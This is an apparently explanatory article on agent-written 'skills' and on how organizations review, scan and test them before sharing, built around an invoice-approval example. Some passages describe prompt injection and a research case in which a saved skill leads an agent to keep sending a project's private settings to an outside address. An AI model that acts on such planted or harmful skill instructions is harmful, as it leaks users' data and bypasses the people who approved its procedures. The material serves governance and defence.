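# Approval gates and staged promotion of agent-written skills into shared use

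## What agent-written skills are and how they come to be shared

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a spreadsheet program. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Companies use skills to record how they want a job done, such as reviewing a contract or writing up an outage. People can write skills by hand, and agents now also write them from their own work. A skill that began as one person's shortcut may turn out to be useful to the whole company, and someone then has to decide whether everyone's agents may load it.

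The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. The company hoped that agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft, had already kept a growing library of code it wrote for itself. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

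Use of skills has grown as fast. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts open standards for agents, took over the format. More than 70 agent platforms support it. Jones announced the transfer in *Agent Skills* and reported that people had listed over a million skills on the public directory skills.sh in seven months and installed them nearly 280 million times. These figures cover public skills, whether people or agents wrote them, but not companies' private libraries. Nobody has published a count of how many skills agents wrote.

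### What a skill contains and when it loads

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Instructions follow in any format. The skill's folder may also hold executable scripts, reference documents, templates, and data files. An optional header field, still experimental, lists tools that the agent may use for the skill without asking permission.

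Agents read skills in stages. At startup, an agent reads the name and description of every skill it has, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them. For example, Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file, which an agent reads only if it has a form to fill. The skill also includes a script that extracts a form's fields, which the agent can run without reading the code.

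An agent must decide whether to open a skill's body from the description alone, so "the description carries the entire burden of triggering," as Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* puts it. The skill won't load when it would help if the description is too narrow, or will load for work it does not fit if the description is too broad. For example, a skill for analysing CSV files (plain-text tables) should probably not load when someone wants to import such a file into a database, though requests for the two tasks share most of their vocabulary. Even when the description matches the task perfectly, the agent may not load the skill, because agents tend to skip skills for simple jobs they can do unaided.

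The choice to load a skill also varies from run to run. The same guide therefore recommends testing with about 20 realistic requests, roughly half of which should not trigger the skill, and running each one three times. A request that should trigger the skill passes if the skill loads in more than half of its runs. Reading the instructions is therefore not enough to decide whether to share a skill, because one with a sound procedure but a careless description will still load for the wrong tasks.

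Skills are also harder to check in advance than the software around them. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, compare them with tools, whose inputs and outputs follow a declared schema, and with fixed workflows. They rate both of those as verifiable before use, and skills as only partly so. Their formal definition treats a skill as six components:

$$s = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{T}, \pi, \mathcal{E})$$

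Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the condition that activates the skill, $\mathcal{I}$ the instructions, $\mathcal{C}$ the circumstances in which they apply, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools, $\pi$ the order of execution and $\mathcal{E}$ the intended effects. In a SKILL.md file, most of these are written as prose. The format requires a description, which roughly covers $\mathcal{A}$, but a skill that omits $\mathcal{C}$ is still valid.

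### How an agent comes to write one

After an agent finishes a long, difficult job, its conversation contains a record of what failed and what worked. The next conversation starts without that knowledge unless the agent writes the method down. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, which documents a feature of the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, the agent saves a procedure after hard multi-step work that the user is likely to repeat. It also patches one of its own skills when a step proves wrong. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes, another open-source agent, does much the same and also saves a procedure after the user corrects its approach.

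Agents sometimes write skills without being asked. After ten model iterations in an OpenClaw session, the agent reviews the conversation in the background for anything worth keeping. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* limits each review to one change and requires evidence that someone corrected the way the agent worked, that the agent reached a far from obvious solution only after failed attempts, or that an existing skill was faulty. Most reviews change nothing. When one does, the agent is supposed to leave out details that apply to only one request, such as a date or a booking.

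Users can also ask for a skill directly. Both agents have a /learn command that turns the current conversation into a skill, and both can work from other material. Hermes, for example, accepts a folder of documentation or an entire book.

The newest way to create a skill is to demonstrate the task. Sood's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had launched a feature that lets Claude learn a task, such as organising invoices in a spreadsheet, from a screen recording. The recording lasts up to about ten minutes and captures the user's screen, clicks, typing and voice. Claude then drafts a skill from it. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* advises people to talk as they work, since a recording cannot show why someone skipped a step or chose one option over another. OpenAI offers a similar feature in its agent Codex, and its *Record & Replay* tells users to review the draft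 and spell out "hidden preferences that matter", including field defaults and decision points. Both companies evidently recognise that a demonstration captures what a person did much better than why they did it.

Someone who shares an agent-written skill may never have read it. Jones describes a shared skill as access to the thinking a colleague has already put into a task, which is a fair description of a skill written by hand. Claude presents its draft on a card with buttons to save or dismiss it, and the user has to expand the card to see the instructions. OpenClaw's background review, by default, makes the change and leaves a notice. A person can have such a skill for months and recommend it to others in good faith, knowing only that the results have been fine.

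### The invoice skill

Suppose an accountant in a company's Dublin office reconciles supplier invoices every month with an agent, which matches each invoice to a purchase order and marks it as ready for payment. In the first month the agent marks an invoice for 7,400 as ready, and the accountant objects that anything over 5,000 goes to the manager. The agent accepts the correction, finishes the batch and saves a skill. The skill's description is: "Reconciles supplier invoices against purchase orders. Use for any invoice-matching task." One line of the body is an instruction to mark matched invoices up to 5,000 as ready for payment and list the rest for the manager.

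The skill works every month, but it contains two unlabeled facts about its owner. The 5,000 is in euros, because every invoice in the conversation was in euros. It is also this particular accountant's approval limit, which the agent could not distinguish from a company rule.

Even a careful agent might have included these details. OpenClaw's rule against one-off details would not exclude them, since both apply to every invoice the accountant handles. OpenClaw also keeps personal facts out of skills, but the agent would first have to recognise the limit as personal. Nothing needs fixing while only the owner uses the skill, because Nous Research describes a skill as instructions for doing a class of task "to your specifications", and these are the accountant's specifications. The line becomes a defect when somebody else's agent loads it. In the notation of Badhe and colleagues, the skill lacks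 its $\mathcal{C}$, an omission that does no harm when the skill has a single user.

### The ladder of reach

A skill's reach is the number of people and agents who will load it, and a promotion is any step that increases that number. OpenClaw's learned skills have the smallest reach, since each belongs to a single agent. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* describes the full range of reach within one product.

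| Rung | How others get the skill | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | They don't; colleagues cannot see it | The author |
| Named colleagues | It appears in their lists, switched off until they enable it | The author; recipients can use it but not edit it |
| A group | It appears in every member's list, switched off until they enable it | The author; members can use it but not edit it |
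| The whole organization | Members install it from a shared library, or an administrator places it in everyone's list, already switched on | The organization |

Companies have also built their own systems for sharing skills. Jones reports that engineers at the payments company Block share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, staff in any job can submit a skill, and a person reviews it before it goes out to colleagues' agents.

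Each time a skill is shared more widely, more people use it, and they phrase their requests in ways the author never tried. Agent Skills advises authors to make descriptions a little pushy, so that the skill loads even when the user does not name the subject. This is good advice for a private list, but in a shared library, a description such as "use for any invoice-matching task" also covers work done by people in purchasing and audit. Each extra skill also takes up context, so an agent with 300 skills enabled starts each task with roughly 30,000 tokens of names and descriptions.

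The data change too. In the London office the agent would apply the accountant's limit to pounds and approve invoices somewhat larger than anyone intended. In Tokyo, where 5,000 yen is a small sum, it would send nearly every invoice to the manager. The Tokyo users would complain within the hour, but the London error could go unnoticed for a year. Contact with other people's data also improves a skill. Jones points out that when colleagues run into an exception the author had not considered, their fix becomes part of the skill for everyone.

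Sharing a skill does not share its permissions. Griffiths (2026) writes in *Build once, run on any agent* that tools and permissions "remain specific to the host", meaning the program in which the agent runs. Badhe and colleagues' rule for safety is that a skill may activate only if its current setting permits all the tools it declares. This stops a skill from using powers that its user lacks. It does not help with the invoice skill, which uses only ordinary tools. A junior colleague with a limit of 1,000 may have the same software rights as the Dublin accountant, and the agent will then mark an invoice for 3,200 as ready for payment without exceeding any permission. A finance director's agent may also be able to release the money.

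As a skill is shared more widely, the biggest change is probably in what users assume about it. Anthropic's *Governing customizations*, a lesson for administrators, lists "untested workflows spreading to teams that assume they were reviewed" among the dangers of ungoverned sharing. Anthropic also tells users to read the files of any skill from a less-trusted source, including colleagues, before they enable it. Some people will do that for a file a colleague has sent them. Probably few will do it for a skill in the company library, where being listed looks like an endorsement, and even fewer for one that an administrator has already switched on. Wider sharing therefore means that more people depend on a skill having been checked, though each has less reason to check it themselves.

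A skill can also enter shared use without being promoted in stages. Hermes lets an administrator point an agent at a shared folder, or tell it to save new skills directly into one that many agents use. Nous Research cautions that such a folder has no write protection of its own, so an agent can change the skills in it if the agent's process has write access. A correction from one accountant then changes the procedure for everyone, without anyone deciding to promote it.

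### Four answers

Organizations now use four main ways to decide when to promote a skill. A named person can read and approve it, as at Brainlabs, and Claude's publishing settings let a company require this step. Software can scan the skill's files for malicious content or run the skill on test tasks, and approve whatever passes. The skill can enter use with little trust and gain a higher rank or more permissions based on its recorded performance. Or it can go live immediately, with the expectation that someone will undo it if it proves bad, which is OpenClaw's default for skills an agent writes for itself.

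Advocates of these answers disagree partly about which defects a check catches. Malicious code and a leaked password leave traces in the files, whereas the invoice skill's defect is a missing word. The advocates also disagree about the delay and workload that review creates. A skill helps nobody while it waits three weeks for a reviewer, and a reviewer with forty skills in the queue may not read any of them closely. They also disagree about how long an approval lasts. When the Dublin accountant's limit goes up, the agent will patch the line, and colleagues' agents may then load text that nobody approved.

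## Approval by a person before a skill is shared

A sign-off is a gate that a skill passes only when a named person approves it. Either an owner or a central team chooses the skills and adds them to everyone's list, or members write skills and submit them to a reviewer, who decides on each one.

### The case for a named approver

The fullest argument for sign-off is in *Prompts are Process*, a page in the handbook of the software company GitLab. Instructions that people follow repeatedly to get a consistent result are a process, and GitLab argues that they are still a process when an agent follows them. A department's processes together make up how it operates, which is its strategy in practice, and the head of the department is supposed to set that strategy. A skill that reaches the whole department therefore changes something the head is answerable for, so the head should agree to it.

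A sales chief may want the sales staff to qualify customers in a new way. If every salesperson has a private skill for preparing calls, the chief's announcement changes very little, because there is no single text to edit. If the department has one skill with one owner, the owner edits it, a colleague reviews the change, and every salesperson's agent follows the new method on the next call. GitLab also answers the complaint that ownership is bureaucracy this way, arguing that one edit at the source is faster than a hundred uncoordinated private ones. The argument is more persuasive about ownership than about review, since a company could give every skill an owner and still let the owner's changes go live unread.

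In software from the legal technology company vLex, law firm staff called Builders submit skills for the whole firm. A Publisher reviews each skill because, once it is approved, anyone in the firm can use it in court filings and client documents. According to vLex's *Reviewing and publishing skills for your organization*, one purpose of the review is that people can rely on any skill in the library "without second-guessing it". The review is needed because most of them will not check the skills themselves.

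The person who signs off on a skill also brings knowledge that its files do not contain. Only someone who knows the company's finances would recognize the 5,000 in the invoice skill as one accountant's limit.

Experiments give some evidence that expert knowledge matters. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent read a task's instructions and wrote a skill for it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with that skill. In all three configurations, these skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skill. Skills curated by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar comparison on financial tasks, with 5,280 evaluations per condition. The mean score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with skills that the agents wrote for themselves, and 0.528 with curated skills. The gain from the agent-written skills was too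 small to distinguish from zero. The curated skills helped most in portfolio construction, where they came with validated solvers, so part of the benefit came from working code rather than good judgment.

People do not always write the better skill, however. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that improves skills automatically. On the SkillsBench tasks, its skills reached a pass rate of 60.7%, against 56.4% for human-curated skills and 45.5% for no skill, though the human-curated skills did better in three of the eight subject areas. Skills that the agent wrote for itself without this optimization again did worse than no skill, at 42.9%.

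All of these results compare skills by who wrote them, whereas a sign-off has a person review a skill that an agent has already written. The results suggest that an agent's first attempt often lacks something an expert could supply, but they do not show that an expert reading the attempt will notice what is missing. The figures also probably understate the quality of agent-written skills like the invoice skill, because the agents in SkillsBench wrote from a task description, while the invoice skill was based on a finished job and a correction from the accountant.

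### Skills that an owner places in members' lists

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can upload a skill or write one in the settings, and it immediately appears in the skill list of everyone in the organization. The skill is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*. Members can turn it off for themselves but cannot delete it, and a mark in the list distinguishes it from skills from other sources. It also loads in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for anyone who signs in with a Claude account. Anthropic's *Release notes* date organization-wide skill management to December 2025.

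A provisioned skill reaches everyone who doesn't switch it off, while people have to look for a skill in a directory. If an owner provisioned the invoice skill, it would also reach several hundred people who never match invoices. Anthropic advises owners to test a skill on their own account first, and to keep specialized skills off by default for people who don't need them.

Enterprise owners can also limit a skill to one group, such as marketing, so that only that group sees it. They bundle the skill into a plugin, a package of skills and other components such as connections to outside software, and assign the plugin to the group. GitLab's *Governance posture*, which maps the company's policy onto the settings of its AI products, warns that Claude cannot keep a skill inside one department, but this is out of date for Enterprise plans.

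An owner who wants the tightest control can turn off the User-created skills setting. Members then can't write skills in Claude or upload them, though they can still use Anthropic's built-in skills and the ones the owner has provisioned. Enterprise companies can restrict only some members by leaving skill creation out of their role. Either way, the company loses its supply of agent-written skills. The Dublin accountant's agent could not have saved its procedure, and nobody in head office would have known there was one worth sharing. A central team would then have to ask people about their work to find out about it.

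Owner provisioning involves no second person, so any review depends on what the owner does before uploading the skill. Some companies therefore add a review process before the upload. Nexthink's *How to Submit a Skill to Claude* describes one in which employees submit skills through a portal and an AI scores and summarizes each one, flagging any that affect especially important services. Security staff review some of the submissions. After approval, the IT department uploads each skill to Claude by hand, because Nexthink found no way to automate that step.

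ChatGPT's controls attach to people instead of to individual skills. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* lists five permissions that administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can set for each role:

- creating and using skills
- uploading skill files
- sharing skills with other members or groups
- publishing skills to the whole workspace
- installing skills for other members, so that ChatGPT uses them automatically

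The installing permission is the closest to Claude's owner provisioning, but an administrator can give it to ordinary members. In effect, the company approves a publisher once, and that person then shares every skill on their own judgment. The advantage is that the company can choose someone who knows the work, such as the head of accounts payable. But that person may then be both the author of a skill and the only human who has read it.

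Administrators can change any skill's audience afterwards, using a separate page that shows each skill's owner, who has access to it, how many people use it and how often it ran in the past 30 days. If a skill is part of a plugin, they can also set an installation policy for each role, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

### Skills that members submit for review

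Suppose the accountant's company is on Claude's Enterprise plan and its owners have set Publishing, which controls what members may add to the company library, to "Requires review". A colleague in London asks for the skill the accountant uses to process invoices in Dublin. The accountant opens the skill, clicks "Publish to org" and can propose making it available to install, installing it by default, or requiring it. The accountant proposes installing it by default and adds a note for the reviewer: "I've used this every month since spring and had no problems."

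The reviewer gets a fixed version of the skill. While the request is pending, the accountant can keep using and editing the original, and the agent can keep patching it, but the company gets those edits only through a new submission. Anthropic also lets the author withdraw a request.

The request goes to the organization's owners and to anyone else whose role lets them manage the library. They see who submitted it and the result of a security scan. When they open it, they see every file in the skill and the proposed way of offering it. If the skill is an update, they also see what changed since the published version. They may also see up to three possible duplicates, each with a reason and a link. The submitter never sees these duplicate notices, and a reviewer can approve the skill despite them. If a version fails the scan, the reviewer cannot approve it until the author has fixed and resubmitted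 it.

The reviewer then decides who gets the skill, either everyone or particular groups, and can overrule the accountant's proposal about how to offer it. Finally, the reviewer approves the skill or sends it back with a note.

The outcome depends on who the reviewer is. An IT administrator would find one short file, no scripts, no duplicates and an author with a good record. The line about 5,000 would look like company policy, so the administrator would probably approve the skill in a few minutes, and the error would reach London.

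A manager from accounts payable would stop at the same line, having set most of the limits. The manager might send the skill back and ask whose limit it is and in which currency. The accountant asks the agent to fix it. In the new version, agents use the limit and currency of whoever is running the skill, and ask if they don't know them. The description now covers only supplier invoices in accounts payable, instead of "any invoice-matching task". The manager approves the skill for the finance group only and changes the offer to "available to install", so that people in other offices at least have to choose it.

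Both reviewers saw the same screen. A company that wants the second result has to get requests to people who know the work, but Claude lets owners and library managers review them, and they may well be IT staff. Anthropic's course for administrators therefore tells them to settle who will review, and for which groups, when they decide to have a review.

Google's Gemini Enterprise has a simpler procedure. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* record that custom skills, with administrator approval of sharing, became generally available on August 13, 2026. Skills are off by default. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* describes one switch that turns skills on, another that lets people share them, and a third that lets people share without approval. If the third switch is off, every request to share waits for an administrator's decision. The skill's author enters the intended recipients'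 email addresses, and the administrator selects who will receive the skill and approves or denies the request.

A reviewer of Gemini skills is also a little less likely to encounter a defect like the one in the invoice skill. Gemini can draft a skill in a chat with the user, but Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills* notes that it does not draw on the context of the conversation. The 5,000 limit would appear in a skill only if somebody typed it or uploaded a skill that another agent had written. Unnoticed personal details are therefore rarer, but Gemini's skills also contain less of what an agent learned while working.

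Merge, whose Agent Handler product connects agents to a company's other software, gives the reviewer less control over the audience. The author chooses the audience when submitting the skill, and approval publishes it to exactly that audience. If the accountant had asked for the entire organization, the manager would have to reject the skill, or approve it and then narrow the audience in a separate step. According to Merge's *Reviewing submissions*, the system records the reviewer and the time on each approved version. A reviewer can reject a skill without giving a reason, but Merge advises against this because the reason is the only feedback the author gets.

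### Reviewing promotion and leaving creation free

Merge requires no review for a skill that only its author can use, "because there is nobody else to protect". An administrator reviews any skill with a wider audience, even a single group. According to Merge's *Publishing skills*, the audience defaults to "Only me" for authors without publishing rights, so they don't submit a skill to the whole company by forgetting to change a setting.

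Authors of personal skills in Merge also cannot submit them for review, and nobody else, including administrators, can open them. This prevents someone from creating a skill without review and sharing it more widely later. The restriction is less convenient for agent-written skills, which usually begin as private shortcuts. To share the invoice procedure after a year of private use, the accountant would have to upload it again as a new skill.

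Claude's "Requires review" setting applies only to skills going into the company library. Members can still share a skill with named colleagues without anyone's approval. They can also share it with an entire group if an administrator has turned that option on, which is off by default. The accountant could therefore send the invoice skill straight to the London colleague without review.

GitLab calls its policy "guided creation". Anyone may build and experiment with skills, but the company controls the step from personal use to a shared, official version. If a skill is for one code repository, the repository's maintainers review it as they would any other change. If it is for one department, an "AI Transformation Owner" approves it. This person works in the department and looks after its skills on behalf of the executive in charge. This seems a sensible way to avoid leaving approval to an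 IT administrator who doesn't know, for example, the invoice rules.

GitLab employees are supposed to answer five questions before proposing a skill for wider use. The first is "Whose process does this encode?", and if the answer is "mine", the skill is not ready. The invoice skill fails this question. The other four concern the right scope, whether an owner is ready to take on the skill, whether people can review and version it, and whether the owner really wants the work done this way.

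GitLab's policy is looser for the skills that reach the most people. For skills that serve the entire company, such as one for summarizing meetings, GitLab recommends releasing a first version quickly and improving it from broad feedback instead of getting an executive's sign-off, because no executive's strategy depends on how people summarize meetings. A central team still owns the skill and decides on its release. This fits poorly with the simple claim that wider reach calls for a stricter decision. GitLab appears to care at least as much about what a skill could change, since it reserves heavier review for sensitive data, regulated work and commitments to customers. On that view, a payment rule used by twelve people in finance deserves more scrutiny than a meeting template used by two thousand.

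A person can also sign off on changes that the agent proposes. Teams can assign work to Claude in Slack through a product called Claude Tag and can keep its skills in a code repository. Claude then suggests improvements based on what it learns in the team's channels by opening a pull request, which is a proposed edit that takes effect once someone merges it. Anthropic has a person review and approve the request before it is merged, and every channel then gets the new text.

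### Three postures and the default settings

In its course for administrators, Anthropic describes three overall rules, or postures, for who may create and spread skills. It does not think any one of them suits most companies, and advises each company to handle skills the way it already handles other tools its employees build.

| Posture | When Anthropic suggests it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Open build, reviewed spread | Members should experiment freely, and the company has a group of people who can vet what spreads | Skill sharing on, Publishing on "Requires review" |
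| Centralized | A staffed central team already builds and distributes the company's tools | Skill sharing off, Publishing off, owner provisioning only |
| Fully open | The organization is small or has high trust, and colleagues would check each other's work anyway | All sharing on, Publishing on "Open" |

The centralized settings stop members from sharing skills through Claude, but members can still write skills for themselves. To prevent that too, an owner has to turn off User-created skills. A company can also combine approaches. The course's example is a financial technology company called Pluto, where members of most groups share freely within their group and a named reviewer handles any wider sharing. In its Payments & Trust group, members may not share a skill, even within the group, until the reviewer has approved it. Pluto relies on its written policy and its reviewer for this, though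 it could also remove the ability to share from that group's role.

A company that never chooses a posture still gets one, through the default for Publishing. These are the starting settings that Anthropic gives for companies that have not chosen one themselves:

| Plan | Starting setting | What stands between a submission and the library |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Open | Nothing |
| Team, if an older setting for organization-wide sharing was off | Off | Members cannot submit |
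| Enterprise, security scanning on | Open | The scan |
| Enterprise, security scanning off or unavailable | Requires review | An owner's approval |
| Enterprise, if the older sharing setting was on | Open | The scan, if it is on |

Scanning is now on by default for Enterprise organizations that had made no choice about it before October 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. In an Enterprise company whose owners have changed neither setting, a passed scan usually replaces the owner's approval. The skill appears in the library a few minutes after a member submits it, without anyone else having read it. Submissions still go through review if the member's role does not allow publishing to the whole organization, or if the company cannot use the scanner (for example, because it manages its own encryption keys) and did not have the older sharing setting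 on. Members can choose to install skills published under "Open", but the author cannot have them installed for everyone.

The scan can't replace review by the manager in accounts payable. It looks for malicious content, and Anthropic cautions that it won't catch a harmless-looking skill that does something its users never intended. It is also unclear whether the invoice skill would be scanned. According to the scanning guide, skills that people create with Claude are exempt and rely on Claude's built-in safeguards, but according to the publishing guide, every submitted version is scanned. If the exemption applies to submissions, a skill that Claude wrote could enter the library without being scanned or read by a person.

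Anthropic's documents also differ on what happens when an owner submits a skill under "Requires review". The course for administrators says "no one can approve their own", which suggests that a second person must approve it. The support page says that a skill submitted by an owner, or by anyone else who can manage the library, skips review and is published at once, or as soon as it passes the scan if scanning is on. Both statements can be true, since an owner's submission creates no request to approve, but an administrator who had read only the course could believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist. A company should assume that an owner can publish alone, because the support page describes what the button does.

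This falls short of Anthropic's own advice in *Skills for enterprise*, which recommends a separation of duties, in which authors do not review their own skills. Owners can follow this advice only by agreeing among themselves to have a colleague review each skill before they share it.

### Reading a skill and knowing what it will do

A reviewer can't reliably predict how an agent will behave from reading a skill's instructions. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a study of skills for software engineering, concluded that a skill's usefulness depends on what it adds to what a particular agent and model would do anyway. A skill for writing unit tests helped because it supplied a procedure that the agent would otherwise have left out. Another skill, with templates for automating work on GitHub, did harm because agents followed the templates where the task's own instructions called for something else.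 A reviewer might well have found nothing wrong with those templates.

*SkillCT* (2026) points out that a skill that helps with one model and one request may behave inconsistently with another model, respond badly to small changes in wording, or lead the agent to act outside the skill's purpose. A reviewer cannot see any of these problems by reading the file once.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that reviewers can do more than read a skill. Anthropic tells companies to run a skill's scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage, and to compare the results with what the skill is supposed to do. It also wants authors to submit three to five test requests with each skill, including some that should not trigger it, and to try them on every model the company uses. Reviewers should see results for the skill on its own and alongside the company's other skills, because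 a new skill with a broad description can take over requests meant for an older one. This is good advice, but companies have to organize the testing themselves. The review screen in Claude provides the files and the scan result, and a reviewer can click "Approve" without anyone having run the skill.

The text of a skill is also more informative than the objection implies. *SkillEval* (2026) scored SKILL.md files on qualities such as whether they make clear when to use the skill, how specific they are and how they deal with failures and edge cases. The scores correlated strongly with how much the skills later raised agents' pass rates. The file therefore contains evidence of how useful a skill will be, although the result doesn't show that a busy manager would score it as well. *SkillCT* relies on people to judge whether a skill's steps make sense as a sequence and, roughly, whether the skill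 describes its task at the right level of generality, both of which are hard to infer from task results. The invoice skill's problem is its level of generality.

Tests might not have caught the fault in the invoice skill. The accountant would have written the test requests from the invoices at hand, all in euros, and judged the results by the accountant's own limit, so the skill would have passed on every model. The manager found the fault by reading one line, using knowledge that was in neither the skill nor the tests. But once the accountant's agent has rewritten that line, the manager can't tell by reading it whether other people's agents will stop and ask for a limit they don't know, so someone has to run the skill to find out.

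## Automatic checks and tests as the gate

Supporters of automatic gates would use test results to decide which skills to share, because software can run a skill far more often than a manager has time to. A skill that passes its checks enters the shared library, often within minutes. People review only the skills that fail or whose results are inconclusive.

### The case for deciding on evidence

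Skills that look sensible can make an agent much worse. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, fell from 50.0% to 20.4% when it used a skill written by GPT-5.5. A skill written by human experts for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.6% to 91.8% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1% to 56.7%. Both models had the same text, so a reviewer could hardly have predicted the difference by reading it.

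Agents can also propose changes faster than people can read them. SkillOpt, the method Yang and colleagues describe, improves a skill by proposing edits and testing them. It kept between one and four edits per benchmark and rejected most of the rest. A human reviewer would have had to read every proposed edit. Waiting for approval also delays the use of new skills. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that turns records of agents' work into skills. By default, Zep admits skills without human approval so that a new procedure can help on the agent's next run.

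The idea goes back at least to Voyager, which wrote programs for tasks in Minecraft and added each one to its library only after verifying that the task had succeeded. Minecraft suits this check because an agent that tries to make a pickaxe either ends up with one or doesn't. Office work rarely has such a clear result, and later systems vary in what they require. Among the 19 skill-creating systems that Badhe and colleagues compare, some test a skill before saving it, others ask a model to judge the draft, and at least one saves skills without any check.

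### Checks that only read the files

The easiest check to run is whether the files have the right form. *Lifecycle & governance* describes the rules of MemClaw, a service that stores skills and delivers them to a company's agents. MemClaw rejects a skill if a required field is missing, if the body is over 40,000 bytes, or if the description is over 160 bytes, though a company can change the description limit. An update must also carry a fingerprint of the version it revises. If someone else has changed the skill since that version, MemClaw refuses the update, so an agent can't overwrite a correction it hasn't seen.

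Scans come next. Claude's scan usually takes one or two minutes and has three outcomes:

| Result | What Claude found | What happens to the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Nothing concerning | It installs with no message |
| Warn | It could not fully verify the skill | People can use it after acknowledging a caution banner |
| Fail | Malicious content | Claude blocks it and gives the reason |

Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Allow anyway" button that lets an owner or library manager release a blocked skill. The decision applies only to that version and removes the banner for everyone with access, so colleagues won't see that the scan had blocked the skill. Another Anthropic guide still says that owners can't approve a blocked skill, which is presumably true where the button isn't available yet. An author who thinks the scan result is wrong has to change the file, because uploading the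 same one again gives the same result.

When a company turns on the scan, its existing skills stay unscanned until someone edits or re-uploads them. Claude also doesn't scan skills that arrive through a connected MCP server, a program that gives agents access to outside tools.

ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, mainly checks whether a skill's name, description and requested access fit its contents, according to OpenClaw's *security audits*. Powerful access is acceptable if users would expect it. For example, an invoice skill may reasonably need to log in to the accounting system, but a weather forecast skill should not. ClawHub combines this analysis with scans from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* lists four possible results (pass, review, warn and malicious) and cautions that even a good result is no guarantee. MemClaw's scan searches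 for personal data and for prompt injection (instructions planted to redirect an agent). Only findings it rates as critical block a skill.

The Dublin accountant's invoice skill would pass all of these, since its format is correct and its contents match its description.

A second model can read a draft for its meaning, which costs more than searching for known patterns but usually much less than running the skill. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) develops such a check for harmful behavior that is saved and later reused. In its example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. When someone later asks for the standard setup on a new machine, the agent leaks the settings again, although the new request is harmless.

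In Mao and colleagues' system, one model reads each new skill, scores its risk and marks unsafe passages. Another model may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, the original goes into the library with a record of the audit, so the check mostly repairs skills instead of blocking them. The system also takes risk into account when an agent later looks for a skill. With both measures, the rate of harm on later benign tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. These rates are probably much higher than a company would see, because half the tasks the agents had learned from were malicious.

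A model judge could do better than a scan on the invoice skill. If prompted to look for amounts without a currency and limits without an owner, it would probably flag the 5,000. It couldn't determine whose limit that was, so the question would still go to a person.

### Checks that run the skill

Running a skill shows what an agent does with it. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this every night for a library that several users' agents share. The system records the agents' work during the day. At night, a model examines each skill's successes and failures and may rewrite the skill or add a new one. The system then picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions and runs them with the old and new versions in idle user environments. A model compares the outcomes, and if the new version does better on task success and stability, every agent gets it the next morning.

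The experiment simulated eight users over six days. With each of the four task categories counted separately, the system had a change to test on 19 nights and accepted one on 6. Scores rose in all four categories, for example from 54.0% to 60.3% in social tasks such as summarizing messages for a board meeting.

The test has two weaknesses. Its tasks come from the same day's sessions that prompted the rewrite, so a skill can pass by fitting those tasks closely. The same model, Qwen3-Max, also performs the tasks, rewrites the skills and judges the results.

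SkillOpt avoids the first of these problems by dividing its tasks into three sets. The optimizer, a model that edits the skill, sees only the agent's attempts on the training set. The gate then scores the edited skill on a selection set and keeps it only if it scores strictly higher than the current version. SkillOpt also gives the optimizer the failed edits so that it won't propose them again. Yang and colleagues take their final results from a test set that neither the optimizer nor the gate has used.

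On six benchmarks, SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average score from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. On spreadsheet tasks, the score rose from 41.8% to 80.7%, compared with 72.9% with an expert-written skill. Much of that gain came from rules such as inspecting a workbook's structure before editing and writing calculated values instead of relying on Excel to recalculate.

The process takes a lot of computation, between 20.8 million and 213.8 million tokens to improve a single skill. It also needs tasks with known answers, like those in benchmarks, and most offices don't have them. The accountant's company has plenty of old invoices, but it may have no record of which ones should have gone to a manager. It would also need a copy of its accounting system in which a mistaken test could not release a payment.

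*TeleTune* (2026) reduces this burden by working from logs of past runs, without a live environment. It changes its skill library only if the new version scores higher on a separate set of logged cases. A company could do the same with its own agents' logs, but old logs can't show everything an agent might do with new instructions.

### Passing by luck

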